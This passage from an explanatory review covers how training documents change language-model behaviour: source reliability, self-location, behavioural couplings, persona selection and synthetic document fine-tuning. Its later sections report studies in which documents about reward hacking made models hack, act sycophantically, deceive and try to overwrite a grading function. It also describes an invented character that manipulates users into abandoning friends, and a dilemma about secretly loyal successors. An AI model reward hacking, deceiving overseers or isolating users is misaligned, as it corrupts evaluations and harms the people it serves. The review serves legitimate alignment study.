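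Matching exact words cannot fully explain this result. The result is weaker evidence that the models reasoned from the statements, because models have closely related representations for "Rome" and "Italy", and for "men" and "male", so an association with one word could spread to the other. The drop in nearly every row suggests that some of the original effect depended on shared words.

### Learning which source to believe

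Berglund and colleagues also tested contradictory descriptions, using a second set of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had two conflicting descriptions, one attributed to TechNews and the other to BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the two. If TechNews had a reliability of 75%, the unattributed description agreed with it for three-quarters of those chatbots. The researchers then asked the largest GPT-3 what each of the remaining 20 chatbots did.

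| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In the 75% row, a model that only reproduced the proportions in its training data would have sided with TechNews 75% of the time. GPT-3 did so 92% of the time, which is closer to the most accurate strategy of always siding with the more reliable source. At 50%, neither source was more reliable, so the 60% result shows only a slight preference.

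This experiment tested only recall. Berglund and colleagues also tried a version in which the model had to act on the more reliable description, but called the early results inconclusive. The recall scores are based on which answer the model gave, not how likely that answer was, so they can't be compared with Meinke and Evans's. If the model always gives its most likely answer, even a slight preference for one source could produce a very high score.

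Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a source's track record affects how much a model later learns from that source. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open-weight model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

In stage one, the model trained on questions and answers about famous people whose names the researchers had replaced with random strings. One question might ask what *xyz* did, with the answer "Queen". Separate documents defined the strings, and each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag were always right, so one linking *xyz* to Cleopatra helped the model predict "Queen". The unreliable tag marked definitions that were always wrong, so if one linked *abc* to Socrates, none of the answers about *abc* were true of Socrates.

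In stage two, the model trained only on definitions of new strings, some marked with each tag. All of these definitions were correct, and nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Yet when the researchers asked questions about the new strings, the model did better on those defined under the reliable tag. The differences were small but consistent over 20 repetitions. Since the tags were meaningless strings, the model can only have learned to treat them differently in stage one.

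The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning is learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary next-word training produced it. The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters, though a weak version appeared even in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number game.

The model's loss was essentially the same on both kinds of definition, so it had not learned the reliably tagged text itself any better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the two kinds differ in how training on them affects the model's answers to related questions. Training on a document moves the weights in a direction determined by its gradient. If the gradient of a definition points roughly the same way as the gradient of a question about the same person, training on the definition also improves the answer. They measured the angle between the two gradients before the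 model had trained on any of the definitions being measured, and found closer alignment for definitions with the reliable tag. They are unsure what causes this alignment.

In a variation, the tags were only mostly right. When they predicted accuracy 95% of the time, the model internalized false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions and answers contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. So a description from a source with a good record can outweigh examples. But on questions that asked directly whom a string stood for, definitions with a brand-new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, which fits poorly with this account. Some of the gap between the two original tags may therefore arise because the model gives less weight to definitions with the unreliable tag, while giving little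 extra weight to those with the reliable one.

Models also start with preferences from pretraining. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned models on conflicting biographies of a thousand invented people. After seeing both versions equally often, Llama-2 7B gave a higher probability to the one written like a newspaper than to the one written like a novel 64% of the time. Writing the test sentence like a novel made no difference. The preference was easy to change, however. For some of the people, the researchers added plainly written biographies that agreed with one version. The preference for newspapers disappeared when these agreed with newspapers and novels equally often, and it reversed when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten.

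A similar pattern holds for text in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models contradictory passages and found that the models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse this preference. All of these studies, except the one by Berglund and colleagues, concern facts about people or the world, so they are only suggestive about rules of conduct. For the shop, they suggest that many copies of the old rulebook could outweigh one copy of the new one, regardless of the letterhead on each.

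### Counting a description in examples

It is hard to say how much weight a description deserves in training data, but in a prompt, an experimenter can set up the problem so that the right weight is known. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) set up such problems in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* and expressed the value of a description as a number of demonstrations. If a model makes the same average error with a description and *n* demonstrations as with *n* + 10 demonstrations and no description, the description is worth ten demonstrations.

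Their theory concerns a simple prediction task. The learner has to work out *d* hidden numbers, and each demonstration is one noisy measurement of a random combination of them. A description is a guess at the hidden numbers. Its specificity, *c*, is high if the guess is close, and its reliability, *p*, is the probability that it is about the right task at all. If *p* is 1 and little else is known, the description is worth about

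c + d + 1

demonstrations before the learner has seen any. With *d* = 5 and *c* = 100, that comes to 106.

A little unreliability destroys most of this value. Suppose the guess is perfect when it is about the right task, but there is a 10% chance that it is about another one. With no examples to check against, the best the learner can do is hedge by scaling the guess down by the factor *p*. Take the error of knowing nothing as 1. When the description is relevant, hedging leaves an error of (1 − p)². When it is irrelevant, the error is 1 + p², worse than knowing nothing. The average is

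p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(1 + p²) = 1 − p²

A small number of demonstrations, *t*, leaves an error of about 1 − t/d. This equals the error left by the description when t = p²d, which is about 4 when *p* is 0.9 and *d* is 5. (The figure is 4.7 in Nguyen and colleagues' worked case, where the learner knows a little more at the start.) Making the description more precise cannot raise its value above that number of demonstrations, but examples can, because they reveal whether the description applies. After 100 demonstrations, a description with *c* = 100 and the same 90% reliability is worth about 84 more.

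Small networks that the researchers trained from scratch on this task came close to the ideal. They also relied on descriptions to the degree that had been useful in training. Networks trained on data where 90% of descriptions were relevant gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in tests where every description was relevant. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar with tags, although there a source's past reliability affected later learning, and here it affects how a network uses its prompt.

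Language models had the simpler task of predicting the next number in a series from a few earlier numbers and a sentence about the series' average. The most precise sentence should have been as informative as about 35 numbers from the series. GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemma 4 31B from Google got that much information from it when they reasoned in writing, but no model got even a third as much with reasoning switched off. When the prompt added that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, the sentence should have been only as informative as 5 numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched this with reasoning, but without it they got only as much information as about 1 number would provide.

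Cook and colleagues found that one piece of code in training could replace about 100 worked examples, but this result depended on an earlier training stage in which other code always agreed with its examples. In the terms of the prompt study, their models had learned from data with fully reliable descriptions. Meinke and Evans's models had no such preparation unless they also trained on matching descriptions.

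### Is a small effect a mistake?

On a charitable reading of Meinke and Evans' result, the models were right to change their predictions so little. A rational learner weighs a new statement against everything else it has read, and a few hundred sentences are very little compared with pretraining. The medical statements also described what chatbots *should* do, and people often break rules. Every medical conversation in the data ended in a refusal, so a good predictor might well expect the next one to end the same way.

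Some arithmetic shows how much distrust this reading requires. Suppose the learner thinks a description of a country's teachers is accurate with probability *q* and otherwise goes by the regional pattern. If the description implies 90% and the pattern implies 20%, its prediction should be 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q). The largest GPT-3's shift to about 30% corresponds to a *q* of about 14%. Llama-2 7B's shift to about 52% corresponds to 45%. In the medical task, the move from 1% to 1.8% would imply that the model gave the statements a weight of less than 1%. (These are rough figures, because an average in nats does not convert exactly into an average probability.)

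Evans has given two reasons to doubt that the models were close to optimal. GPT-3 and Llama-2 were about equally capable but responded very differently to the same text, so they can't both have weighed it correctly unless their pretraining gave them very different reasons to trust it. Matching descriptions should also have made a bigger difference. A learner that has seen profiles match the statements about France and Spain has good reason to believe the one about Italy, but for the largest GPT-3 the effect rose only from 0.52 to 0.64 nats. In the medical task, the effect was lower with matching descriptions, at 0.42, though the uncertainty is wide enough that this may be noise.

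He also says he is not sure how to define or calculate the optimum, or whether it should depend on the pretraining data. The prompt experiments avoid this difficulty, and they show that models answering without written reasoning clearly made too little use of precise descriptions. Acting on a description from training also happens without written reasoning, so distrust of the descriptions is probably not the whole explanation for the small effects. Models may also be poor at using them. But reading a description in a prompt is a different process from learning one through changes to the weights, so a shortfall in the first does not establish a shortfall in the second.

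### A policy whose examples break it

Suppose that in the shop's old transcripts, staff called a manager for only 20% of refunds above $200, and the shop adds articles about the rule. If the articles had effects as large as those in the weather and teacher tasks, the assistant would call a manager for between 26% and 52% of these refunds. That would be an improvement, but the assistant would still break the rule for at least 48% of them. Removing or correcting the bad transcripts would probably be a better use of effort than writing more articles.

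The bad transcripts may also do lasting damage. If they keep contradicting documents headed "Shop policy", the assistant may come to treat that heading as a sign of an unreliable source and learn less from the next document that carries it. No one has shown this for rules of conduct, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result would predict it. That is a reason to fix the examples before the next policy update.

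Descriptions have much more influence when the examples leave a question open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on documents explaining the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy tended to prefer affordable options in art and transport, and the second tended to take pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations fit either explanation, so the documents could determine which one the model generalized from.

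Lopsided examples are a milder problem than contradictory ones. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o invented ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, using worked examples that heavily over-represented a few shift sizes. The model was less accurate on other shifts. Training on the cipher's code removed much of this bias, and training on both the code and the lopsided examples worked best. By analogy, a shop whose transcripts nearly all involve refunds of around $50 could reasonably expect articles about the $200 limit to help.

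Later training on unrelated examples can also weaken a policy. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a model trained on 3,000 synthetic documents scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on instructions and replies. Later training on unrelated instructions eroded the gain. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for breaking a constitution it has learned is a much harsher test because it opposes the policy directly.

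The assistant could have learned to call a manager either from the articles or from the 20% of cases in which staff followed the rule. To find out whether the articles have any effect, the shop would need to train a control copy on the transcripts alone.

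## How a model comes to apply a description to itself

A shop that trains a model on articles about its refund assistant relies on the model to treat the next customer's message as one that this assistant is answering. The articles do not tell it to do this. If it doesn't, it may still learn the assistant's $200 refund limit, but as a fact about some other system.

### The amnesiac and the newspaper

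Berglund and colleagues illustrate the missing step with a story about the actor Brad Pitt, who wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper article about a man called Brad Pitt. If the article says that Pitt needs daily medication for a severe health problem, he will not act on this until he suspects that he is the man in the article. He has the facts but lacks self-locating knowledge, the knowledge of who, where or when one is.

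The example has a history in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells John Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library. More reading won't tell him who or where he is, because neither text states that he is Lingens or that this is the library it describes. Sider's *Perry on the Essential Indexical* quotes another of Perry's cases, in which a man follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket to warn the shopper with the torn sack. He knows throughout that someone is making a mess, but he stops only when he realises that he is that shopper.

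The same step matters for Berglund and colleagues' worry about safety tests. A model that has learned which answers score well won't use that information unless something connects it to the current prompt. Their definition of situational awareness therefore requires a model to know in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, to be able to recognise which stage of that process it is in, and to hold both kinds of knowledge as knowledge about itself.

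Their chatbot tests required less than this. Because the main prompt named Pangolin, a model could succeed by predicting what Pangolin would write, much as a novelist writes a character's lines without believing that she is the character. This is enough for most practical purposes, since a customer deals with whatever the model writes. Applying a description to itself can therefore mean simply that the model's replies follow the description. But a model's account of how Claude behaves can differ from its account of how it behaves itself.

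### Working out a name from behaviour

A name in the prompt is the most direct cue. An alias such as "Latent's AI assistant" works only if the model also recalls whose alias it is, which made the two-hop prompts harder. A system prompt can supply the link with an instruction to act as the shop's refund assistant. The model's own behaviour can also give it some evidence about which description applies to it.

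Imran and colleagues call this last kind of inference out-of-context abduction. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. If the lawn is wet, it may have rained, but if the day has been dry and there is a sprinkler nearby, the sprinkler is the better explanation. In their naming test, the replies in the prompt were the observations, and the chatbot descriptions from training were the possible explanations.

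This worked only for GPT-4o and Pangolin. A single German reply was enough for GPT-4o to call itself Pangolin, and it gave the next most common name, Axolotl, less than 1% of the time. But after a conversation full of words beginning with vowels, it called itself Axolotl less often than it did with no conversation.

The names Albatross and Axolotl have more tokens than Pangolin, which may make them harder to produce. Imran and colleagues point out that this can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour than the other two. The strength of the evidence may matter more. Few assistants answer English questions in German, as Pangolin does, whereas Albatross's wrong yes-or-no answers could be mistakes, and Axolotl's run of vowels is easy to miss.

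After the first batch of training on vowel-heavy replies, GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin as well as Axolotl. Some of the rise in "Axolotl" may therefore have come from the model being generally more willing to claim one of the names it had read about.

Imran and colleagues suggest two ways the Pangolin result could arise. The model might infer the description "answers in German" from the replies and then recall whose description it is. Or training might have placed the name and the description so close together in the model's internal representations that German replies activate both. They leave it to others to tell these apart, which could be done by asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the model shares its name with an amphibian. A model that reasons in steps could answer such questions, but one that relies on a simple association should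 struggle.

### Traits that arrive together

A model can also pick up a character's other trait without ever naming the character. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba and gpt-oss-20B from OpenAI, and three invented characters with two traits each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics and quantum computing to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends and rely on it instead.

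For each character, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash write 1,000 documents in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary educational web text and trained the models to predict the next word. Then they tested each trait with ten questions, sampled ten replies to each, and had another model judge the replies. Both traits were at or near 0% for every character.

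In the next stage, they trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two traits. For Ducky, these were basic science questions with answers in a rubber duck's voice, and the instructions for writing them did not mention friendship. Before this stage, the model never gave Ducky's advice to users who wrote about trouble with a friend. Afterwards, it often urged them to let the friendship go and rely on the assistant. A copy that had not been trained on the documents learned the same voice from the same answers, but it never encouraged users to turn against their friends.

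Across both models and all three characters, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of replies. Hahm and colleagues call it a behavioural coupling when training a model to show one behaviour also brings out another. The table gives results from their further tests on Qwen3.5-9B, all after the model was trained on the documents.

| Test | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second trait, with no further training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
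| Second trait, after training on a similar trait that the documents do not describe | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 0% (teacher's voice), 4% (Mickey Mouse's voice) |
| Second trait, with a prompt for the first trait | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Third trait, after training on the first | 100% | 71% | 64% |
| First trait, after training on the second | 100% | 97% | 0% |

The second row shows that not just any further training releases the hidden trait. Teaching the model to explain science like Mickey Mouse gave it Mickey's voice completely but left its advice about friends almost unchanged. For the third row, the researchers did no further training and only told the model in its system prompt that it was, for example, a cheerful rubber duck companion. The wording mattered a good deal (three versions of Quanquer's prompt gave 58%, 62% and 21%), but without the documents, every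 prompt gave 0%.

Another 1,000 documents per character introduced the third trait and linked it to the second, but never to the first. Ducky's extra documents said that an AI that wants the user to itself recommends whisky as a birthday present for school classmates, hoping to cause trouble between friends. A judge model checked the whole collection and found no document that described both the duck voice and the whisky advice. Yet after training on duck-voiced science answers, Qwen recommended whisky in 64% of replies.

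A change to the model's internal activity could also serve as the cue. Hahm and colleagues measured how this activity differed between replies with and without the first trait, then added that difference to the activity while the model was writing. At best, the second trait appeared in 60% to 90% of replies, depending on the character. These are the best results from many settings, each tested with only ten replies, so they show that the link can be triggered this way but give little evidence of how reliably.

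Some documents stated the link between the traits directly. The instructions for Acaciawl's documents called the two preferences "a marker of Acaciawl" and stated that anyone who prefers another animal to the owl also prefers another tree to the acacia. A model that had simply learned these statements would name acacias after training on owls and avoid them after training on cats. Acaciawl's extra documents did the same for its third trait, a love of the Korean city Gumi, which may be why that figure reached 100%.

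Ducky is better evidence that sharing a character is enough, because the instructions for its original documents contained no such rule. Ducky also had the lowest figures for prompting and for the third trait, which are probably a fairer guide to the effect of training on ordinary documents. Its training was still not strictly description-only, because the instructions did not forbid dialogue. An excerpt from a novel could show Ducky talking someone out of a friendship.

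The last row of the table shows that a coupling can work in only one direction. Training on replies that discourage friendship did not bring out the duck voice at all. Hahm and colleagues suggest that these replies may have taught the model not to sound like a duck because they were written in sober prose, but they did not test this. If they are right, demonstrating one part of a policy in the wrong style could suppress another part.

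### When a test finds nothing

If Hahm and colleagues had stopped after training the models on 1,000 documents about a character, they would have seen no visible effect on behaviour, even though the models had learned something. A description can be stored in the weights without affecting any reply until the model gets a suitable cue, so a null result rules out an effect only under the cues that the experimenter tried.

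If the shop's assistant ignores the refund limit after training on the articles, the shop should try a few cues before giving up on the articles. It could put the assistant's name in the prompt, state its role, or train it on a few examples of another habit the articles mention. It should try the same cues on a control copy that was not trained on the articles, because enough prompting can get a model to do almost anything. Hahm and colleagues' results are convincing largely because the same prompts and training did not produce the second trait in models that had not been trained on the documents.

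Berglund and colleagues repeated a single sentence 300 times and saw no real improvement. The test prompt contained the chatbot's name, so a missing name can't explain the failure. But a name does not always work as a cue, as the largest GPT-3's failure with Pangolin showed.

Hidden couplings also make it harder to show that a model is safe. A company that trains a model to sound like a rubber duck has no obvious reason to check its advice about friendship. Hahm and colleagues recommend testing models under a range of prompts and further training. Prompting takes much less compute than training. They also removed the second trait in advance by training the model against 1,000 examples of it, and training on the first trait then no longer brought it out. But this works only if the developer already knows which trait to remove, and the list of cues that might reveal an unknown one is endless.

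### A persona or a rule

Training may select a persona, a character that the model can write as, and the model may then show the described behaviour because it belongs to that persona. This is a rival to the reading used so far, in which the model learns a description and then applies it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state this view most fully in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that models learn in pretraining to simulate a huge range of people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

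On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. To predict the effect of training a model to give reply *y* to input *x*, one should ask what sort of character would give that reply. This helps to explain why models trained to write insecure code have later expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider effect largely disappears.

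Marks and colleagues interpret the Pangolin experiment in the same way. They treat a sentence saying that Pangolin answers in German as direct evidence about a persona, and a reply in German as indirect evidence. They describe the experiment as a plain success, but Pangolin's scores were weaker than that suggests. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

The persona reading does fit Ducky well, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that after the documents, the model treats its next reply as coming from one of three characters, with these weights:

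sober assistant : playful assistant : Ducky = 10,000 : 1 : 1

Ducky's advice would then appear in about one of every 10,000 replies, so a test with 100 replies would almost certainly miss it. Training on science answers in a duck's voice all but rules out the sober assistant, who would never write them. The playful assistant and Ducky would both write them, so their odds stay at 1 to 1 however many examples the model sees, and Ducky's advice should now appear in about half of the replies. Training on answers in Mickey Mouse's voice would count against both Ducky and the sober assistant, so the advice would stay rare. A model that had never read about Ducky would have no such character to select.

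This explains why the trait was absent after training on the documents, why it later appeared suddenly, and why some rates were intermediate. But training makes small changes to the weights and does not literally perform this kind of calculation. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that the documents may have taught the model to associate a duck voice with hostility to friendship, so that strengthening one strengthens the other. The third trait is slightly harder for the persona reading to explain. The extra documents did not use the original characters' names, so the model had to combine traits from two sets of documents into a character that neither set described.

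For a policy, it matters which reading is right. Many personas would refer a large refund to a manager, but no familiar persona has a limit of exactly $200. If the articles only made the assistant write like a cautious employee, it might also hesitate over a $90 refund or refer discount requests, which the policy never mentions.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, looked at how far a habit spreads beyond the persona that a model had during training. They trained 120 models, covering two base systems, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours included mentioning goblins, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. For each model, they measured how narrowly the habit had spread:

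narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A version of Llama-3.1-8B that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under others, a narrowness of only 9.6 points. Before training, Zhao and colleagues had also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt, which they take to represent its default persona. The greater this distance, the narrower the habit turned out to be. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. (The abstract has this backwards, with "similarity" where the results show distance.)

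They then deliberately changed the distance. They first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. When they then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step. For goblins, the first step reduced narrowness only from 61.9 to 51.3.

These results support the idea that a habit spreads further when the model learns it in something like its usual character. They are weaker evidence that the model selects a persona instead of learning a rule. Zhao and colleagues trained on demonstrations, not descriptions, and none of their behaviours had a condition as exact as a refund limit. Their distance measure also picks up differences between prompts that have nothing to do with character, so a model that had merely tied a habit to unusual wording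 would show much the same pattern.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to separating the two readings because its characters follow arbitrary rules. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on stories about people who help others. When told not to do something, a helpful character starts talking about bees, and a dismissive one talks about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary chats afterwards, the assistant followed the helpful character's rule about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the preference reversed, so the model had learned both rules, and which one it used depended on its current manner.

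Here the cue was the characters' resemblance to the assistant. The stories never said that the assistant was one of these people, and all of the characters were human. In early tests, stories about AI characters did not have a significantly greater effect. The characters acted out the bee and crow rules, so these stories were demonstrations, but another experiment conveyed a trait only through narration. Its characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they either enjoyed or disliked the work. When offered a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, the assistant picked the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories suggesting enjoyment, 16% after stories suggesting dislike, and 43% after neutral stories.

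The researchers say this complicates the persona selection model. Hardly any character in pretraining text talks about bees when told not to do something, so training can't just have selected a persona that already existed. They suggest the language model links the rule to an internal state and applies it whenever a new conversation produces a similar enough state. On this account, the persona affects when the learned rule applies.

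The shop could test for this by giving the assistant a $90 refund request and a $340 one under its usual system prompt, then the same two requests under a prompt that makes it brusque. If the assistant sends only the $340 request to a manager under both prompts, applying the limit does not depend on its manner. If the brusque version pays both but can still state the limit when asked, the rule is still in the weights and the new manner has stopped the model from applying it.

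## Documents about how an AI system behaves

Pangolin and Ducky are invented, and few developers want a model that behaves like either. They are more likely to ask whether documents that describe a real assistant by name change what that assistant does. Researchers usually test this with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). One language model writes articles, stories and reports that treat chosen facts as true, and a second model trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

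### From a statement of facts to a training set

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) list the steps most clearly in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. The researcher starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world where the facts are true. For the shop's refund rule, it might cover when the shop introduced the $200 limit, what fraud prompted it and how customers reacted. The researcher then summarizes this as a list of key facts, such as "the assistant pays refunds of up to $200 itself".

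For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as trade magazines, staff newsletters and consumer forums. It then comes up with specific ideas for each type, such as a forum thread in which a customer complains about waiting for a manager, and writes several documents for each idea. Finally, it criticises and revises each document to make it more realistic and consistent. Wang and colleagues at first found that revision helped a great deal, but they later discovered that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

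The second model then learns to predict each token of each document from the tokens before it. For a document with tokens d₁ to d_T, training lowers

loss = −Σ log p(d_t | d₁, …, d_{t−1})

This is the pretraining loss, so the data contain no user, assistant's turn or correct reply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly models hold false facts taught this way. They trained on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a short tag, excluded from the loss, in front of every synthetic document. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. They also found that training on varied documents generalised better than training on paraphrases of the universe context, which extends the lesson of the Pangolin paraphrases.

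SDF can train a model on demonstrations as well as descriptions. For example, the forum thread contains a demonstration if it quotes the assistant's reply to the customer. Some of the studies below excluded such passages and others did not, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary experiments, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, on whether training on documents about this behaviour alone changes how often a model does it. They generated a pro-hacking set of documents, in which Anthropic's assistant Claude always hacks when it gets the chance, and an anti-hacking set, in which it never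 does. Both sets discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations of it.

The pro-hacking set had 149.9 million tokens and the anti-hacking set 92.3 million, and each model trained on one set for three passes. Words related to reward hacking and machine learning were about equally frequent in both, so vocabulary alone can't explain a difference between the resulting models. The difference in size probably doesn't matter much either, since most of the change in hacking came within about the first 59 million training tokens.

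The sets also taught different facts about the world, which is a bigger problem. The pro-hacking documents describe Anthropic's training environments as easy to exploit and hacking as the most efficient way to earn reward. The anti-hacking documents describe the environments as secure and following the user's intent as the way to earn the most reward. A model might hack more because it expects Claude to hack, or because it has learned that hacking is an efficient way to earn reward. Only the first would be acting on a description of behaviour, and the experiment can't separate the two.

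For the main test, a language model wrote tasks that invite hacking. One task is to write a persuasive review of a phone, and the reply counts as a hack if it exaggerates the phone's features or plays down reported faults. The prompt included examples of harmless replies and an instruction to reason in a scratchpad hidden from oversight. Some of the criteria were vague (one was whether a description of an artwork is pretentious), so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute rates.

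| Model and measure | No documents | Pro-hacking | Anti-hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller Claude models, and the largest model comes from a separate series of several sizes. Two sizes in that series did not follow the pattern. Pro-hacking documents did not increase hacking in size L, and Hu and colleagues could not identify why. Anti-hacking documents did not reduce it in size S, which went off task in 10–15% of its replies even before this training.

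Training on either set also made the models somewhat less capable, so the fairest comparison is between the two sets. In both models in the table, the pro-hacking version hacked about two and a half times as often as the anti-hacking version. The effect is real but small compared with what the documents described. After training on 150 million tokens of documents in which Claude *always* hacks, the largest model hacked in about one reply in eleven.

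Reward-seeking reasoning rose much more sharply than hacking, and the rise was greater in larger models. It also rose in the largest model after training on the anti-hacking documents, even as hacking fell. Some of those documents described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward, so a model could reason about reward and still behave well. A monitor that treated every mention of reward in the scratchpad as a sign of hacking would have rated this model worse than the untrained one.

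The researchers then gave the Haiku models a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, and tested them more widely. The pro-hacking model became more deceptive and more sycophantic, giving political answers that matched the user's stated views. In a coding test where the model could overwrite the function that graded it, the pro-hacking model tried to in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on no documents and 0.01% for the anti-hacking model. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

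All of these tests let the model write in a scratchpad first, so none clearly shows out-of-context reasoning. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the sycophancy test with the model answering directly. Pro-hacking documents still made sycophantic answers more likely after the formatting stage and after the standard version of reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anti-hacking documents made them less likely after every version of that reinforcement learning. Neither set had an effect after supervised training. So documents can change an answer without written reasoning, although this evidence covers only choices between two political opinions.

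### What survived post-training

Formatting practice is a weak test of persistence, so Hu and colleagues also gave the Haiku models more realistic post-training, either supervised training on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

The most severe effects disappeared. Attempts to overwrite the grading function fell to zero or within error of zero. Deception on the model-written tasks returned to its usual level, except after one version of the reinforcement learning, where the rate of deceptive reasoning was 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

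Weaker effects often persisted. The pro-hacking models hacked slightly more than the others after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences may be noise. The anti-hacking models still hacked less after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training. At least one of the two sets of documents still affected sycophancy after every kind of post-training except supervised training on Anthropic's production data, after which neither had a significant effect.

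The likely reason, according to Hu and colleagues, is that supervised training uses replies from outside the model, while reinforcement learning uses replies the model writes itself. The model's own replies will show a tendency the documents have taught, and reinforcement learning won't remove it unless the reward penalises it. They ran the two methods separately, and expect that a real pipeline, which applies one after the other, would remove more of the tendency.

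The documents' influence can also persist without being visible. In a further experiment, supervised training reduced reward-seeking reasoning to a low rate in all the models, which were then trained in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. Every model learned to hack more, but those that had earlier trained on pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often. *Behavioral Couplings* shows the same pattern more starkly, with traits that stayed at 0% after training on the documents and appeared only after later fine-tuning.

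### Documents mixed into pretraining

Hu and colleagues gave their models the documents in one block at the end of pretraining, which makes the facts unusually prominent. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, mixed theirs in throughout pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, with the systems behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

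The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had used 2,671 of the questions as seeds for the synthetic documents. The rest came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

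| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents, AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents, AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a very large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The documents about bad behaviour moved the model by only six points, and only on the questions they came from. The filtered model is better evidence that gloomy writing about AI does harm, because it chose badly less often on both sets of questions.

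These figures are far larger than Hu and colleagues', but the documents were also much closer to the test. For each seed question, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents on each side. Each document describes an AI system making that choice in a similar situation and explains why it rejected the alternative, so it is nearly a worked example of the question. The textbook questions only partly address this worry, because they pose the same kind of dilemma in the same two-option format.

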